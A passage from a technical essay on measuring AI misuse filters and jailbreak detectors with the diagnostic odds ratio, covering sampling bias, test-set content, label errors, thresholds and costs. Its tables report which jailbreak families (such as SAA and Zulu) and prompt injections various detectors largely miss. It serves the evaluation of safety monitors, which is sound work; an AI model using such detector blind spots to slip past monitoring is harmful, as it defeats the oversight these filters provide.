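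The distortion can be even larger in practice. Alonzo reanalyzes a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had an ultrasound stress test of the heart. Only 78 had the X-ray examination that establishes whether the coronary arteries are diseased. They included 62.5% of the patients with a positive stress test and 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among these 78, the stress test had a detection rate of 74% and a specificity of 65%. Correcting for the uneven selection changed these estimates to 24% and 94%, but the DOR was 5.3 both before and after the correction.

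The correction uses the known totals of flagged and unflagged requests. In the traffic example, each reviewed flagged request stands for 10 requests and each reviewed unflagged request for 100, so multiplying the rows by 10 and 100 restores the full table. Both error rates, precision and the base rate can then be calculated from it. A company that has kept its totals should do this, because it learns much more than the DOR. If the totals are missing, or an outside researcher receives only the labeled samples, the DOR can still be calculated but the two error rates cannot.

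### Random selection within each group

Both the DOR and the correction depend on how reviewers choose items. Write w for the share of each cell that reviewers label. The DOR in the reviewed sample is then

true DOR × (w(TP) × w(TN)) / (w(FP) × w(FN))

If selection is random among flagged items, w(TP) equals w(FP), and if it is random among unflagged items, w(FN) equals w(TN). When both hold, the fraction is 1. Knottnerus (1987), in *The Effects of Disease Verification and Referral*, reached the equivalent conclusion for general practice. If a symptom makes people more likely to see a doctor, but the still unknown disease doesn't directly affect whether they go, the odds ratio between symptom and disease stays the same, while the likelihood ratio changes.

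Real review queues often violate the condition. If some unflagged requests reach reviewers through user complaints, harmful requests will be overrepresented in the unflagged sample. If a harmful unflagged request were three times as likely as a benign one to reach a reviewer, the estimated DOR would fall from 931 to 310. Choosing unflagged requests with high scores has a similar effect, but an evaluator can correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) studies how best to divide content into bins and allocate labels among them when estimating a filter's detection rate, and applies the method to Reddit.

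Even a proper random sample may contain very few misses. In the traffic example, five misses among 12,637 labeled requests give an interval for the DOR of about 390 to 2,200. If chance had produced two misses instead, the estimate would have been 2,300, and with eight, 580. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes this difficulty in a test of an AI scanner that looks for violations in transcripts of AI agents at work. Violations were too rare for simple random sampling, so the plan was for people to grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. It was still hard to reach the target of 100 confirmed violations, and the intervals for the scanner's detection rate were wide.

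### The case for the Matthews correlation coefficient

Chicco, Starovoitov and Jurman (2021), in *The Benefits of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, recommend the MCC over the DOR. They accept that the MCC depends on the balance of classes and the DOR does not, but they object that the DOR can be high even when a classifier is poor in some respect. The MCC is high only if the detection rate, specificity, precision and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged items that are benign) are all high.

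The two measures usually agree. Chicco and colleagues rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 and calculated them for all 4.2 million possible tables of 5 to 100 items with at least one error of each kind. The correlation between them was 0.95. The argument therefore rests on extreme cases, and the main one has 1,001,000 positive items and 2 negative ones:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as positive | 1,000,000 | 1 |
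| Classified as negative | 1,000 | 1 |

They read the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.02 as similar to random guessing, and the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of 1,000, or 0.999 after rescaling, as almost perfect prediction.

Much of this false confidence comes from having only two negatives. The standard error of the log DOR is √(1 + 1 + 0.001 + 0.000001), or 1.41, and the 95% interval runs from about 60 to 16,000. The classifier got one negative right and one wrong, so its specificity could be almost anything from 1% to 99%, and no summary of this table can establish how it treats negatives. The rescaling also exaggerates the result because it divides the DOR by the DOR plus one. A mediocre classifier that is right 91% of the time on each class scores 0.99.

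The low MCC is also partly due to the mix. If the set held 1,001,000 negatives and the classifier still got half of them right, its MCC would be 0.58 instead of 0.02, but its DOR would still be 1,000. That DOR is flattering for a classifier that is wrong about half of the negatives, and it is that high because the very low miss rate offsets those errors.

In their second case, the DOR gives the better description. A classifier correctly labels 100,000 of 1,100,000 positives and 1 of 11 negatives. Its DOR is 0.01, far worse than chance. Chicco and colleagues object that the DOR does not reflect the classifier's 99.99% precision. But 99.999% of items are positive, so an item the classifier marks as positive is ten times as likely to be negative as one picked at random. The MCC, at about −0.01, barely reflects this.

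They also quote Glas and colleagues' advice on when to use the DOR, and conclude from it that the DOR works badly on imbalanced datasets. But that advice was about the balance between misses and false alarms, not the balance between classes.

The point about precision is stronger, and it does not need an extreme table. At a base rate of 1%, the example filter has a DOR of 931, yet two out of three of its flags are wrong. The DOR does not show this, and no measure that ignores the base rate could. The MCC does fall, from 0.93 to 0.55, but only when the test set has the lower base rate. Developers who tested the filter on a balanced set would see 0.93, which gives no hint of the low precision in real traffic. Because the MCC depends on the test set's base rate, it is also awkward for comparing results from different test sets. Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this drawback in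 *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, though they consider the MCC a particularly reliable measure. An operator who knows the base rate of its traffic can instead calculate precision from that rate and the filter's two error rates.

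## Why can the same filter score differently on another test set?

The DOR is independent of the base rate only if the filter has the same false positive and false negative rates on both test sets and the reference labels are correct. Test sets differ in the kinds of harmful and benign items they contain, which changes these rates. Most also contain some wrong labels, which make the measured DOR depend on the base rate.

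### Clear and borderline items

A detection rate is an average over the harmful prompts chosen for the test set, and a false alarm rate is an average over the benign ones. Suppose the example filter catches 99% of blatantly harmful prompts but only 79% of borderline ones. Suppose it also flags 0.5% of ordinary benign prompts but 8% of borderline ones, which resemble harmful requests. Its overall detection rate of 95% and false alarm rate of 2% then hold only if a fifth of each class is borderline.

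| Borderline share of each class | Detection rate | False alarm rate | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 0.5% | 19,701 |
| 5% | 98% | 0.9% | 5,551 |
| 20% | 95% | 2% | 931 |
| 50% | 89% | 4.3% | 182 |
| 100% | 79% | 8% | 43 |

The DOR varies by a factor of more than 400 across the rows, even though the filter treats each kind of prompt the same way in every row and the base rate has no effect. Adding 5% of borderline prompts to a set of clear cases cuts the DOR by almost three quarters.

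Pooling several test sets can give a lower DOR than any of them has separately, because the DOR of a mixed set is not an average of the DORs of its parts. Suppose a filter gives higher scores to prompts in English than to prompts in Thai. In English it catches 99% of harmful prompts and flags 10% of benign ones, and in Thai it catches 90% and flags 1%. Its DOR is 891 in each language. If the harmful and benign prompts are each split equally between the two languages, the filter catches 94.5% of harmful prompts and flags 5.5% of benign ones overall, and its DOR falls to 295.

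### Medical tests and prevalence

A medical test's measured accuracy can change with the mix of patients, which researchers call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease defined by a cutoff on a continuous trait, such as blood sugar for diabetes. Where the disease is rare, more of the sick patients lie just above the cutoff, where a test easily misses them, and most healthy people lie far below it. The detection rate therefore falls and specificity rises. In one modeled scenario, both varied by 30% and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

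A similar pattern appears in 6,909 real studies of medical tests from Cochrane reviews. The odds of detecting a sick patient were 1.47 times as high in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence as in the quarter with the lowest (interval 1.37 to 1.58). The odds of correctly clearing a healthy patient were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51). The DOR is the product of these two odds, so it would be roughly 30% lower in the high-prevalence studies.

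These changes come from differences between patients rather than from prevalence itself. Clinics with a higher prevalence tend to see different patients, for example because other doctors have already screened them. Across 23 meta-analyses with 416 studies, the detection rate or the specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and the highest prevalence. The change was statistically significant in eight of the 23.

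The DOR can hide a large change in the two rates because they often move in opposite directions. For CT scans that look for blood clots in the lungs, the estimated detection rate rose from 69% at a prevalence of 25% to 98% at a prevalence of 82%, while specificity fell from 97% to 58%. The DOR was about 70 at both ends, even though the scan missed nearly a third of the clots at the lower prevalence and raised false alarms for 42% of patients without clots at the higher one.

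In other cases, a small change in the detection rate and specificity produces a large change in the DOR. *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay for the diagnosis of Clostridium difficile* pools studies of a test for a gut infection. In six studies with a prevalence below 15%, the detection rate was 99%, the specificity was 96%, and the pooled DOR was 2,672. In 16 studies with a higher prevalence, the figures were 97%, 95%, and 682. Chance could explain the difference in DOR, since the interval for the low-prevalence studies ran from 142 to 50,398.

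Glas and colleagues warned that the DOR probably depends on the severity of disease, as all other measures of test performance do. Their ovarian cancer data also show that it depends on what doctors are looking for. MRI had a DOR of 77 for metastases in the peritoneum, 15 in the liver and 3.2 in the lymph nodes. Ultrasound had the lowest DOR of the three imaging tests for the peritoneum but the highest for the liver, at 54, although only seven of the patients scanned with it had liver metastases.

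### Seven safety test sets with the same base rate

Differences in content have a large effect on safety test sets too. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, took about 200 items from each of seven public test sets, roughly half of them harmful, and asked language models to flag or pass each one. Since the base rate was the same throughout, it cannot explain any differences. These are approximate DORs for three of the models, calculated from the published error rates:

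| Test set | Items | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | prompts with responses | 12 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| WildGuard | prompts, some adversarial | 22 | 20 | 35 |
| Aegis | prompts and exchanges | 37 | 13 | 5.4 |
| Ethics | descriptions of actions | 47 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| ToxiChat | online dialogue | 89 | 102 | 25 |
| ToxiGen | statements about social groups | 99 | 19 | 39 |
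| XSTest | prompts that test for needless refusals | no misses | no misses | 53 |

Gemma missed 13% of the harmful items on both ToxiChat (a Reddit dataset, distinct from ToxicChat) and BeaverTails, but its false alarm rate was 7% on ToxiChat and 36% on BeaverTails. The DOR intervals, 34 to 233 on ToxiChat and 6 to 24 on BeaverTails, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking of the models also changes with the test set. OLMo has the lowest DOR on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful items, and the highest on WildGuard, although its lead there could be due to chance.

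A filter can also do badly because the test set covers harms that the filter's developers left out. Hu also tested four dedicated filters. One of them, ShieldGemma, has a policy that covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails.

### Curated prompts and real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much the false alarm rate changes between curated and real prompts. They studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in the main model's internal signals, such as its hidden states, and not just in the text of the prompt. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then used the same threshold on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, both collections of real users' messages.

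A detector called MTK had a false alarm rate on ToxicChat of between 11.6% and 27.2% across the four language models it monitored. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%, but most detectors exceeded that on most models. On WildChat, the rate was above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms there, so sample size was not the cause of its high rate on ToxicChat.

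The effect on the DOR is large. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on the Llama-2 model. This gives a DOR of about 524 at a false alarm rate of 5%, but about 89 at the 23.6% rate that the same threshold produced on ToxicChat. Only the benign prompts differ between these two figures. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought false alarms back to about 5% but cut average detection to 57%.

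The false alarm rate can be higher still on benign prompts that test designers chose because they look suspicious. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi ran five filters from different vendors on paraphrases of 150 such prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. At their default thresholds, the filters flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases.

### Types of attack

The choice of harmful items matters at least as much. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on twelve families of jailbreak, with the threshold set on ToxicChat. These are the results for six of the families on Llama-2, where the false alarm rate was 5.4%:

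| Attack family | Attacks tested | Detection rate | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | 80 | 96.3% | 450 |
| AutoDAN | 500 | 93.6% | 256 |
| PAIR | 500 | 76.8% | 58 |
| DrAttack | 500 | 58.4% | 25 |
| SAA | 500 | 11.4% | 2.3 |
| Zulu | 500 | 3.4% | 0.6 |

Every row uses the same filter, threshold and benign prompts. This filter would look strong on a test set of IJP and AutoDAN attacks and useless on one of SAA and Zulu attacks.

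The attack families a filter catches depend partly on the examples its developers used. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half malicious. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with prompts resembling SAA attacks, detection of SAA attacks on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. A filter therefore tends to score higher on a test set whose attacks resemble the ones its developers worked with.

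The type of attack can also determine which of two filters has the higher DOR. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran LlamaGuard and PromptGuard 2 on 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total. LlamaGuard flagged 3.0% of the benign prompts and PromptGuard 2 flagged 0.4%.

| Type of prompt | LlamaGuard: detection rate (DOR) | PromptGuard 2: detection rate (DOR) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4% (1,211) | 36.7% (144) |
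| Jailbreaks | 28.9% (13) | 48.5% (234) |
| Indirect prompt injections | 27.4% (12) | 37.3% (148) |

LlamaGuard's DOR is about eight times PromptGuard 2's on plain harmful requests, but PromptGuard 2's is about eighteen times LlamaGuard's on jailbreaks. On a test set that mixes the two types, the proportion of each would determine which filter has the higher DOR.

### Datasets that the filter has not seen

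In his main experiment, Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models and tested them in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, he split all the prompts at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so the classifier had always been trained on other prompts from the datasets it was tested on. In the stricter test, he left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out.

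A classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 in the stricter test. Across four language models, the area fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Results for individual datasets varied more. On the jayavibhav dataset, where half the prompts are malicious, accuracy was 94.5% when the classifier had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when it had not. If the errors were evenly divided between misses and false alarms, the DOR would fall from about 300 to about 5.

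One likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognize the dataset instead of the attack. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so any sign of a prompt's source, such as the layout of an email, also reveals its label. Fomin found that a separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But datasets that contain both classes also had a large gap, and he tried seven standard remedies without closing it.

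The results for single datasets show how much freedom an evaluator has. In the stricter test, the Llama-based classifier caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It flagged 0.4% of the Dolly prompts but 17.4% of a collection of emails from the company Enron. To calculate a DOR, an evaluator has to pair a malicious dataset with a benign one. AdvBench with Dolly gives about 2,500, and HarmBench with the Enron emails gives 3.6. (Fomin retrained the classifier for each dataset, so these figures come from slightly different versions of it.)

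### Random errors in the labels

Wrong labels distort the DOR even if two test sets have identical content. Suppose each label in a set is wrong with probability *e*, regardless of the item and the filter's decision. A perfect filter then appears to make errors. In a set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts with *e* = 1%, about ten harmful prompts are labeled benign. The filter rightly flags them, but they count as false alarms. About ten benign prompts are labeled harmful, and they count as misses when the filter rightly passes them. The measured DOR is about (990 × 990) / (10 × 10) = 9,801.

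For a base rate B, the four cells of a perfect filter's table, as shares of the set, are

TP = B(1 − e), FN = (1 − B)e, FP = Be, TN = (1 − B)(1 − e)

B and 1 − B cancel, which leaves

measured DOR = ((1 − e) / e)²

This value is also a ceiling for every other filter. The DOR equals the odds of a harmful label among flagged items divided by the same odds among unflagged items. However good the filter is, the expected share of items with a harmful label cannot be above 1 − *e* among flagged items or below *e* among unflagged items, so the measured DOR can exceed the ceiling only by chance.

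A measured DOR also puts an upper limit on the label error rate, *e*. If label errors are random and the set is large, *e* is at most 1 / (1 + √DOR), which is also the formula for lam%. A DOR of 931 would mean that at most 3.2% of the labels are wrong.

For an imperfect filter with detection rate D and false alarm rate F, each cell contains some items from the other class:

TP = B × D × (1 − e) + (1 − B) × F × e

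FN = B × (1 − D) × (1 − e) + (1 − B) × (1 − F) × e

FP = B × D × e + (1 − B) × F × (1 − e)

TN = B × (1 − D) × e + (1 − B) × (1 − F) × (1 − e)

The base rate no longer cancels. Take a filter with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, which has a true DOR of 1,881. With 2% of labels wrong, an evaluator who tests it on 100,000 prompts would on average find the following:

| As measured | 50% harmful | 1% harmful |
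|---|---|---|
| True positives | 46,560 | 951 |
| Misses | 3,440 | 2,009 |
| False alarms | 1,440 | 989 |
| True negatives | 48,560 | 96,051 |
| Detection rate | 93.1% | 32.1% |
| False alarm rate | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| DOR | 456 | 46 |

The set with a 1% base rate has 99,000 benign prompts, and 2% of them, or 1,980, are mislabeled as harmful. These outnumber the correctly labeled harmful prompts by two to one. The filter correctly passes nearly all of the mislabeled prompts, but each pass counts as a miss in the table.

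Even very accurate labels can have a large effect at a low base rate:

| Wrong labels | Perfect filter, any base rate | 95% / 1% filter, 50% harmful | 95% / 1% filter, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 1,881 | 1,881 |
| 0.5% | 39,601 | 1,158 | 173 |
| 1% | 9,801 | 800 | 91 |
| 2% | 2,401 | 456 | 46 |
| 5% | 361 | 154 | 18 |
| 10% | 81 | 51 | 8.7 |

Label errors also shrink the differences between filters' scores. On a balanced set with 5% of labels wrong, a perfect filter scores only 2.3 times as high as one that misses 5% of harmful prompts.

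Label errors that are not random can instead raise the DOR. If the labeler and the filter misjudge the same prompt in the same way, the filter's mistake counts as a correct decision. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, the 95% / 1% filter makes 50 misses and 10 false alarms. If the labeler makes the same mistake on half of the misses and half of the false alarms, and on no other prompts, the measured table has 25 misses and 5 false alarms, and the DOR rises from 1,881 to about 7,750. This is a risk when one language model supplies the labels and a closely related model serves as the filter.

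### How accurate are the labels?

Estimates of the share of wrong labels in safety test sets range from under 1% to more than 10%. *ATBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, is at the low end. Five of its authors checked every record and changed the safe or unsafe label on five records, or 0.5%. If that were the rate of remaining errors, the ceiling on the odds ratio would be 39,601. However, the reviewers corrected existing labels instead of labeling from scratch, which probably made them less likely to disagree.

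Independent annotators disagree more often. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of items from BeaverTails. If two annotators err independently with probability *e*, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of items. Disagreement of 10–20% would then mean that each mislabels 5–11% of items, and a set labeled by one of them would have a ceiling on the measured odds ratio of between about 320 and 60. If three independent annotators each erred on 5.3% of items, their majority vote would be wrong on only 0.8%, which would raise the ceiling to about 15,000. In practice, annotators tend to mislabel the same difficult items, so the gain is smaller.

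Some test sets contain many difficult items. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes prompts drawn from the mistakes of a strong filter. Human annotators agreed on whether these prompts were harmful with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter's DOR on such prompts depends heavily on which annotators labeled them.

Label quality also differs between sets. Hu had two language models relabel 25 items from each of six test sets under the published policies. The models matched every XSTest label, but their kappas for Aegis imply that they disagreed with four or five of its 25 labels. They mostly agreed with each other on Aegis, so the labels may be wrong, or the original annotators may have read the policy differently. These rates are rough because only 25 items were relabeled per set.

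In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined 32,460 items from nine datasets and used three language models to relabel them. All three models gave the same label to 20,133 items, and people decided the labels for the other 12,327, or 38%. The 38% overstates disagreement about harm, because it includes items that all three models labeled unsafe but put in different categories.

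Many evaluators use automated graders to decide whether a model's response is harmful. The grader's errors then limit the DOR that a perfect filter can get. Because the filter's decisions match the truth, its measured DOR equals the grader's own DOR against the truth. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders with human labels on 330 responses to jailbreaks, 73 of them successful. The best grader, JADES, was 95.2% accurate. Its published scores imply that it missed 6 successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 10 failed ones as successful. If JADES supplied the reference labels, a filter that agreed with the human labelers on every response would therefore have a measured DOR of only about 276. With the JailbreakBench grader, which was 85.5% accurate, the same filter's measured DOR would be about 23.

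### Prompts, responses and policies

Labelers sometimes disagree because they apply different definitions. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a response that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes, which the original dataset labels safe. The researchers call that label a mistake because their policy forbids false information that could harm the public. Under a policy that covered only help with crimes, the label would be correct. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 model responses that an automated grader had classed as harmful and found that only three met a stricter definition, which required harmful content that a person could act on.

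Labels for prompts and labels for whole exchanges differ even more. A malicious prompt often leads to a harmless exchange because the model refuses. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares these labels on 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. The prompt labels matched an AI judge's labels for the exchanges on 63% of the pairs, and matched two human annotators' labels on 61% and 57%. The published agreement figures imply that 542 of the prompts were labeled malicious, but the judge labeled only 157 of the resulting exchanges harmful. A filter that reproduced the prompt labels perfectly would have a false alarm rate of 43% and a DOR of about 34 when scored against the judge's labels.

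### What two test sets must share

Before anyone compares DORs from two test sets, the labels in both sets should apply to the same unit, either prompts or exchanges, and follow the same policy. Correcting a mismatch requires new labels.

The sets also need a similar mix of content within each class, including the types of harm and attack, the share of borderline cases, and the source of the benign items. If the mixes differ but both evaluators report error rates for each type, a reader can recalculate the overall rates for an agreed mix. For example, an equal mix of the six attack families in the MTK table gives a detection rate of 57% and a DOR of 23. The reader has to average the rates rather than the DORs, because averaging the six DORs gives 132 instead of 23.

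Wrong labels should be rare compared with the filter's own errors. One can check this by comparing the expected number of benign items labeled harmful with the number of real misses, and the number of harmful items labeled benign with the number of real false alarms. In the example with a 1% base rate, 1,980 benign prompts were mislabeled and the filter had only 50 real misses, so the measured DOR mostly reflected the label errors. If label errors are not rare, two DORs are comparable only when the test sets have similar label error rates and similar base rates, which removes much of the reason for using the DOR.

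The filter must also be the same, including its threshold and any instructions. Hu's models answered A to flag an item or B to pass it. When Hu swapped the two letters, Gemma's false alarm rate on WildGuard fell from 25% to 6% and its miss rate rose from 12% to 30%.

Testing two filters on the same items avoids differences in content and labels, but the result applies only to similar content. Fomin tested LlamaGuard and PromptGuard 2 on the same prompts, and each had a much higher DOR than the other on a different type of harmful prompt.

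## Does a higher diagnostic odds ratio mean a better filter?

A higher DOR does not necessarily mean a better filter. A filter that catches more harmful requests than another and raises fewer false alarms always has the higher DOR, because both improvements increase it. But a filter with the higher DOR may miss far more harmful requests than the other, or flag far more benign ones. Which filter is better then depends on how common harmful requests are and how serious each kind of error is.

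### Similar DORs, opposite filters

Suppose a broad filter catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 1% of benign ones. A narrow filter catches only 50% of harmful requests but flags just 0.01% of benign ones. Their DORs are almost equal:

Broad filter: (0.99 / 0.01) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 9,801

Narrow filter: (0.50 / 0.50) × (0.9999 / 0.0001) = 9,999

On a million requests, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, they would on average do the following:

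| | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 99 | 50 |
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 50 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Precision | 1% | 33% |

Reviewers who checked every flag would read about 10,100 requests from the broad filter to find 99 harmful ones, or 150 requests from the narrow filter to find 50. A company worried that its AI could help someone with biological weapons might accept the extra reading, but one that blocks every flagged request might not want to turn away 10,000 legitimate requests in a million. The spam track's lam% measure ranks filters exactly as the DOR does, so it cannot separate these two either.

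Real results can show the same pattern. Mayoral-Vilches tested phishing detectors on 1,000 emails. A simple rule based on domains and web hosting caught 83.8% of the phishing emails with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. His small cybersecurity model, which generated an answer only when its fast classifier was unsure, caught 92.6% with a false alarm rate of 6.8%. The DOR is about 2,600 for the rule and 170 for the model, although the rule missed more than twice as much phishing. The model has slightly higher balanced accuracy, at 92.9% against 91.8%. The rule's DOR is also very uncertain, because 0.2% of at most 1,000 emails is only one or two false alarms. Mayoral-Vilches recommends the model for a queue that analysts review, where a false alarm does little harm.

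### How large does an odds ratio have to be?

An odds ratio that is considered strong in research on the causes of disease can be useless for classifying individual cases. *Limitations of the odds ratio in gauging the performance* (2004) gives the example of a medical marker with an odds ratio of 3. If the marker wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, it correctly flags only 25% of sick ones. The paper concludes that useful classification requires odds ratios so high that epidemiologists rarely see them, and that no single measure of association can describe how well a marker classifies people.

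The 25% comes from solving the DOR formula for the detection rate D, with F as the false alarm rate:

D = DOR × F / (1 − F + DOR × F)

The same formula gives the detection rates that go with larger DORs:

| DOR | Detection rate at 10% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 91% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Even a filter with a DOR of 100 misses about half of the harmful requests if its false alarm rate is 1%. Each row lists different filters that share a DOR. A row also describes a single filter at several thresholds only if its DOR stays the same as the threshold moves, which depends on the filter's scores.

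### The DOR at different thresholds

Glas and colleagues give a condition under which the DOR is the same at every threshold. The scores, or some transformation of them, must follow logistic distributions with the same standard deviation among harmful and benign items. A logistic distribution is a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. If its mean is m and its scale is s, the odds that a score exceeds a threshold t are e^((m − t)/s). Dividing the odds for harmful items by the odds for benign items gives

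DOR = e^((m(harmful) − t)/s) / e^((m(benign) − t)/s) = e^((m(harmful) − m(benign))/s)

The threshold t cancels. Raising it shrinks the odds of a flag by the same factor in both groups.

With normal distributions, the diagnostic odds ratio depends on the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmful and benign requests are normally distributed with the same standard deviation and means three standard deviations apart. At the balanced threshold, halfway between the means, the share of harmful requests the filter misses equals the share of benign requests it flags.

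| False alarm rate | Detection rate | DOR | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (balanced threshold) | 93.3% | 195 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 91.2% | 198 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 75.0% | 297 | 0.74 |
| 0.1% | 46.4% | 865 | 0.46 |
| 0.01% | 23.6% | 3,090 | 0.24 |

The filter's score for each request is the same in all five rows. In the last row, the filter misses three quarters of the harmful requests, yet its DOR is 16 times as high as in the first row.

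The DOR rises as the threshold moves away from the balanced point in either direction because of the shape of the normal distribution. The further a threshold is above the mean, the larger the factor by which raising it a little more cuts the odds of exceeding it. Any threshold above the balanced point is further from the benign mean than from the harmful mean, so raising it cuts the odds of a false alarm by a larger factor than the odds of a detection. Lowering the threshold from the balanced point cuts the odds of a miss by a larger factor than it increases the odds of a false alarm.

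This makes the DOR a poor guide for choosing a threshold. Böhning, Holling and Patilea (2011), in *A limitation of the diagnostic-odds ratio in determining an optimal cut-off value*, proved that for two normal distributions with equal variances the logarithm of the DOR is a convex function of the threshold. The DOR is lowest at the balanced threshold and rises as the threshold moves away in either direction. An operator who looks for the highest DOR will therefore move toward a filter that flags almost nothing or one that flags almost everything. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* adds that under these conditions no threshold has the highest DOR.

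The same paper gives a bound that does not require normal distributions. If a filter flags only items whose features are more than k times as likely among harmful items as among benign ones, its DOR is at least k − 1. So when a few items are overwhelmingly likely to be harmful, an evaluator can get a very high DOR by flagging only those.

Böhning and colleagues consider Youden's index a better choice. In the example, the index peaks at the balanced threshold, but it gives the two rates equal weight, which rarely suits a misuse filter. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, choosing the threshold by Youden's index amounts to treating a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. At the balanced threshold, only about one flag in 700 would be correct.

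How the broad and narrow filters compare also depends on the shape of the score distributions. An operator could raise the broad filter's threshold until it flagged only 0.01% of benign requests, like the narrow filter. If the broad filter's scores for harmful and benign requests followed logistic distributions of equal spread, it would then catch 49.5% of harmful requests, almost the same as the narrow filter's 50%. If they followed normal distributions of equal spread, it would catch 82%, making it much better than the narrow filter at separating harmful from benign requests, despite its slightly lower DOR.

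### Two thresholds for one jailbreak detector

Some filters do have a stable DOR over part of their range. Mayoral-Vilches published results for two thresholds of his classifier on WildJailbreak, a set with 2,000 harmful and 210 benign requests:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | DOR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | 222 | 14 | 112 (64–196) |
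| 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% | 90 | 34 | 110 (72–168) |

The logistic model fits these figures well. A constant DOR determines the area under the ROC curve, and a constant DOR of 112 implies an area of 0.966, the value Mayoral-Vilches reports.

These results do not contradict Böhning and colleagues, because both thresholds are close to the balanced point, where the DOR changes little under either model. Two normal distributions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.966 would give DORs of about 86 and 88 at these false alarm rates, which is just as stable. The models differ more at thresholds further from the balanced point. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the classifier would catch 10% of the harmful requests under the logistic model and 31% under the normal model. A set with 210 benign requests is too small to show which is right, because 0.1% of 210 is less than one request.

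One threshold may also suit an operator better than the other, even though their DORs are equal. If 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful, the lower threshold would catch 66 more harmful requests but raise about 9,400 more false alarms, or 143 for each additional harmful request caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

### Base rate and costs

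An operator can combine the two error rates with the base rate B and the cost of each error:

expected cost per request = B × (1 − D) × cost of a miss + (1 − B) × F × cost of a false alarm

The better filter is the one whose misses and false alarms do less total expected harm. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the broad filter is better than the narrow one only if a miss is more than about 202 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 100 is harmful, the broad filter is better if a miss is more than twice as bad. Each filter's DOR is the same at both base rates, so comparing DORs can't show which filter is better.

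The harms of misses and false alarms are hard to estimate, and they depend on what happens after a flag. A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time if flags go to review, or denies a legitimate user an answer if the application blocks the request. An operator who cannot quantify the harm of a miss can still calculate the break-even ratio, as in the examples above, and judge whether the true ratio is likely to be higher or lower.

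### The precision bound

Precision needs no cost estimates, only the base rate and the positive likelihood ratio, D / F, by which a flag multiplies the prior odds. To reach a precision of p, a filter therefore needs

positive likelihood ratio ≥ [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − B) / B]

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses this bound to criticize the tools that US courts consult when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. The paper's "99-to-1 rule" is that if 1% of people will go on to commit a violent offense, a tool must be 99 times as likely to flag them as to flag others for half of its flags to be correct. For 90% precision, the ratio must be 891. The same algebra applies to any classifier.

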